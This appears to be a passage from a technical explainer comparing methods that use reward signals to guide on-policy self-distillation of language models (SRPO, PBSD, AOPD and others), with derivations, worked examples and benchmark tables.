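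RLSD scored only 44.8% in the same test. That test's teacher was trained by reward maximisation, so its log-ratios plausibly carried good information about the reward, and RLSD's clipping discards most of it. With a smaller student and a different teacher, RLSD did slightly better than plain distillation (21.6% against 20.9%). Tightly limiting the teacher's influence makes more sense when there is little reason to trust the teacher.

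### Routing attempts to different losses

SRPO, the method of Li and colleagues, uses the reward to choose a loss for each attempt. It trains on successful attempts with GRPO, and on failed ones with SDPO if the teacher has useful information. As the student fails less often, more of the training uses GRPO's reward-based loss.

In an experiment on chemistry questions, applying SDPO only to failures kept most of its benefit, while applying it only to successes lowered accuracy and made training unstable. When the student is already right, training it to match a teacher that has read another correct attempt mostly replaces one valid solution with another.

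SRPO also gives less weight to positions where the teacher's distribution has high entropy. The following results compare SRPO with its two components after ten hours of training on the science and tool-use tasks.

| Model | GRPO | SDPO | SRPO without entropy weights | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.7 | 66.7 | – | 74.2 |

*I-SDPO* argues against this routing using the example of a group with one successful attempt and fifteen failures. SRPO removes the fifteen failures from GRPO, which weakens the comparison that shows what led to success. I-SDPO therefore keeps the whole group in GRPO if any attempt succeeds, and distils only when all attempts fail and a reference answer exists.

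The objection is correct about the noise, but less signal is lost than it implies. At a success rate of $p$, successful attempts supply a fraction $1-p$ of the expected policy gradient, which is 94% here. The larger problem may be that distillation now determines the update for fifteen of the sixteen attempts, so a bad teacher can easily outweigh the one success.

SRPO's lead didn't carry over to another set of experiments. Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B with the same three kinds of method and reported results from the final checkpoint. SRPO averaged 63.5% on maths, below GRPO (63.8%) and OPSD (64.2%). It scored 62.1% on tool use, against 68.8% for GRPO and 61.3% before training. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, SRPO beat both GRPO and OPSD on maths.

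### Reweighting the teacher

Yu and colleagues propose changing the target that the student copies. They maximise the reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the teacher, which gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the formula for the optimal teacher, except that it reweights the informed teacher's responses instead of the student's. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and $\beta = 0.5$, the reweighted teacher is right 92% of the time. The reweighted teacher's expected reward is never lower than the original teacher's.

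Their practical method, PBSD, doesn't observe $r$. For each prompt, the teacher writes a response $y^+$ and the student writes $y^-$, and training treats $y^+$ as the better one. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{q(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{q(y^-)}\right].$$

Nothing checks which response is correct. If the student happens to be right and the teacher wrong, the loss still favours the wrong answer.

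PBSD therefore doesn't train the student toward the reweighted teacher in the formula. With a fixed teacher and a student that can represent any distribution, the average gradient is zero only when the student matches the original teacher. At that point, every response is equally likely to appear as $y^+$ or $y^-$. The paper doesn't discuss this. KL matching also ends at the teacher, but its updates along the way differ.

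That approach may still be good. On maths, PBSD averaged 65.2% with Qwen3-8B, one point above OPSD, and was also ahead with the two smaller models. It had the best tool-use score at all three sizes. There were small exceptions on one maths contest, HMMT 2025, where GRPO led with the 8B model and OPSD with the 4B model. If a checker exists, one could keep only the pairs where the teacher passes and the student fails, so that the preferences reflect the reward.

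### Advantage-based on-policy distillation

Sabbaghi and colleagues use the reward to judge each piece of the teacher's advice. Their method, AOPD, maximises

$$J_{\text{AOPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac1H\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{a\sim q(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[A^\pi(s_t,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\big]\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the frozen student that generated the responses, and $\pi_\theta$ is the student being updated. Without the advantage $A^\pi$, this would be ordinary forward-KL distillation. If the teacher $q$ were the same as the student, the gradient would be the policy gradient, up to scale. AOPD is in effect reward maximisation that concentrates on tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability.

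Measuring each advantage directly would require trying the teacher's token and letting the student finish the response many times. Sabbaghi and colleagues avoid this with an estimator that needs only the student's existing attempts and their final rewards $R$:

$$\frac{R-b}{H}\sum_t\Big[w_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t) - \sum_a q(a\mid s_t)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\Big], \qquad w_t = \frac{q(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

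The baseline $b$ is the average reward of the other attempts in the group. The ratio $w_t$ converts an average over the student's tokens into one over the teacher's. On average, the term with $w_t$ weights each token by the expected reward after it, and the sum over $a$ subtracts the expected reward in that state, which leaves the advantage.

After an above-average result, AOPD reinforces the tokens the student wrote, especially those the teacher also supports, and makes the teacher's alternatives less likely. After a below-average result, it does the reverse. Large ratios make the estimate noisy, so it caps $w_t$ at 4 and limits $q(a)$ to four times the student's probability.

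At the plus sign in the earlier Python program, the student writes `+` with probability 0.9 and `)` with probability 0.1, and the teacher's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. If the student passes the tests 10% of the time after `+` and 90% of the time after `)`, its success rate is 18%, and the advantages are −0.08 and +0.72. If one of the group's other three attempts passed, $b$ is 1/3. The table shows the weight that each possible outcome puts on the two log-probabilities, before dividing by $H$.

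| Outcome | Probability | Weight on `+` | Weight on `)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes `+`, fails | 0.81 | −0.007 | +0.133 |
| Writes `+`, passes | 0.09 | +0.015 | −0.267 |
| Writes `)`, passes | 0.09 | −0.133 | +2.400 |
| Writes `)`, fails | 0.01 | +0.067 | −1.200 |
| **Average** | | **−0.016** | **+0.288** |

The averages equal the teacher's capped probabilities times the advantages, $0.2\times(-0.08)$ and $0.4\times0.72$. Even an attempt in which the student writes a plus and fails makes the bracket more likely. But three-quarters of the average push towards the bracket comes from the 9% of attempts in which the student writes the bracket and passes, so the estimate is still noisy.

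The guarantee of improvement comes from an idealised update that maximises the AOPD objective minus a penalty for moving away from the current student. In each state, the new policy $\pi^+$ is proportional to $\pi + \eta\,qA^\pi$, and its average advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^+}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big] = \frac{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\big[A^\pi(s,a)^2\big]}{1+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]} \;\ge\; 0.$$

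The advantage appears both as a weight in the update and in the measure of the update's effect, so it is squared. In the example, a capped step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises the bracket's probability from 0.10 to 0.125 and the success rate from 18% to 20%.

The square also protects the student when the teacher favors a bad action. In the L/R example, L has an advantage of −0.36 for the student, although the teacher chooses it 90% of the time. A forward-KL step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises the probability of L from 0.10 to 0.17, while the AOPD step lowers it to 0.087. Because the average advantage is non-negative in every state, the performance-difference identity implies that the total reward can't fall, whichever states the new student visits.

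The theorem assumes exact advantages, a separate distribution for every state and a small enough exact update. Real runs estimate the advantages from four attempts per prompt, and changing the probabilities in one state also changes them in others. AOPD is also short-sighted by design, because it steers the student away from L when the student can't yet finish it, even though a student that fully copied the teacher would succeed 86% of the time.

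The table gives a selection of the self-distillation results. OpenThoughts is a set of problems held out from the maths training data.

| Student and test | Before training | GRPO | OPSD | AOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 27.5 | 30.6 | 41.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, OpenThoughts | 68.8 | 78.5 | 72.7 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 22.3 | 15.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, OpenThoughts | 56.6 | 71.8 | 55.2 | 70.2 |
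| Qwen2.5-7B, biology (SciKnowEval) | 20.0 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, biology (SciKnowEval) | 36.0 | 38.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine (MedQA) | 72.7 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code (MultiPL-E) | 38.3 | 39.9 | 38.2 | 38.5 |

AOPD usually beats the other methods, sometimes by a wide margin, but on biology it left Qwen3-4B worse than before training and 12 points behind OPSD. That test has only 50 questions, so this gap and AOPD's 12-point lead over GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B each amount to six questions and call for caution. On AIME 2024, AOPD's lead over OPSD with Qwen3-8B is about three problems. The distillation methods also used different sampling settings in training.

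### When every attempt fails, and when there is no reward

Letting the reward control the teacher is a disadvantage on the hardest problems. If every attempt in a group fails, RLSD's advantage and AOPD's $R - b$ are both zero, so neither method learns from the group, however informative the error messages are. SDPO can learn from such groups, as it did on single hard programming problems. SRPO and a plain sum can too, if the feedback is useful to the teacher, but the reward then does nothing to counter the teacher's mistakes.

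Without any observed reward, the protection is gone on every prompt. SRPO can't sort attempts into successes and failures, OPDVR can't identify which of the teacher's corrections conflict with the result, and RLSD and AOPD have no advantage to compute. An objective that adds a reward term to a distillation term is left with only the distillation term. PBSD still runs, because it assumes that the teacher's answer is better.

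A language model judge could supply the missing scores, but AOPD's guarantee would then apply to the judge's scores, not to what users want. Without any scores, the training signal in the L/R example shows that the teacher prefers L, but not that the student, with its current skills, would usually fail there.
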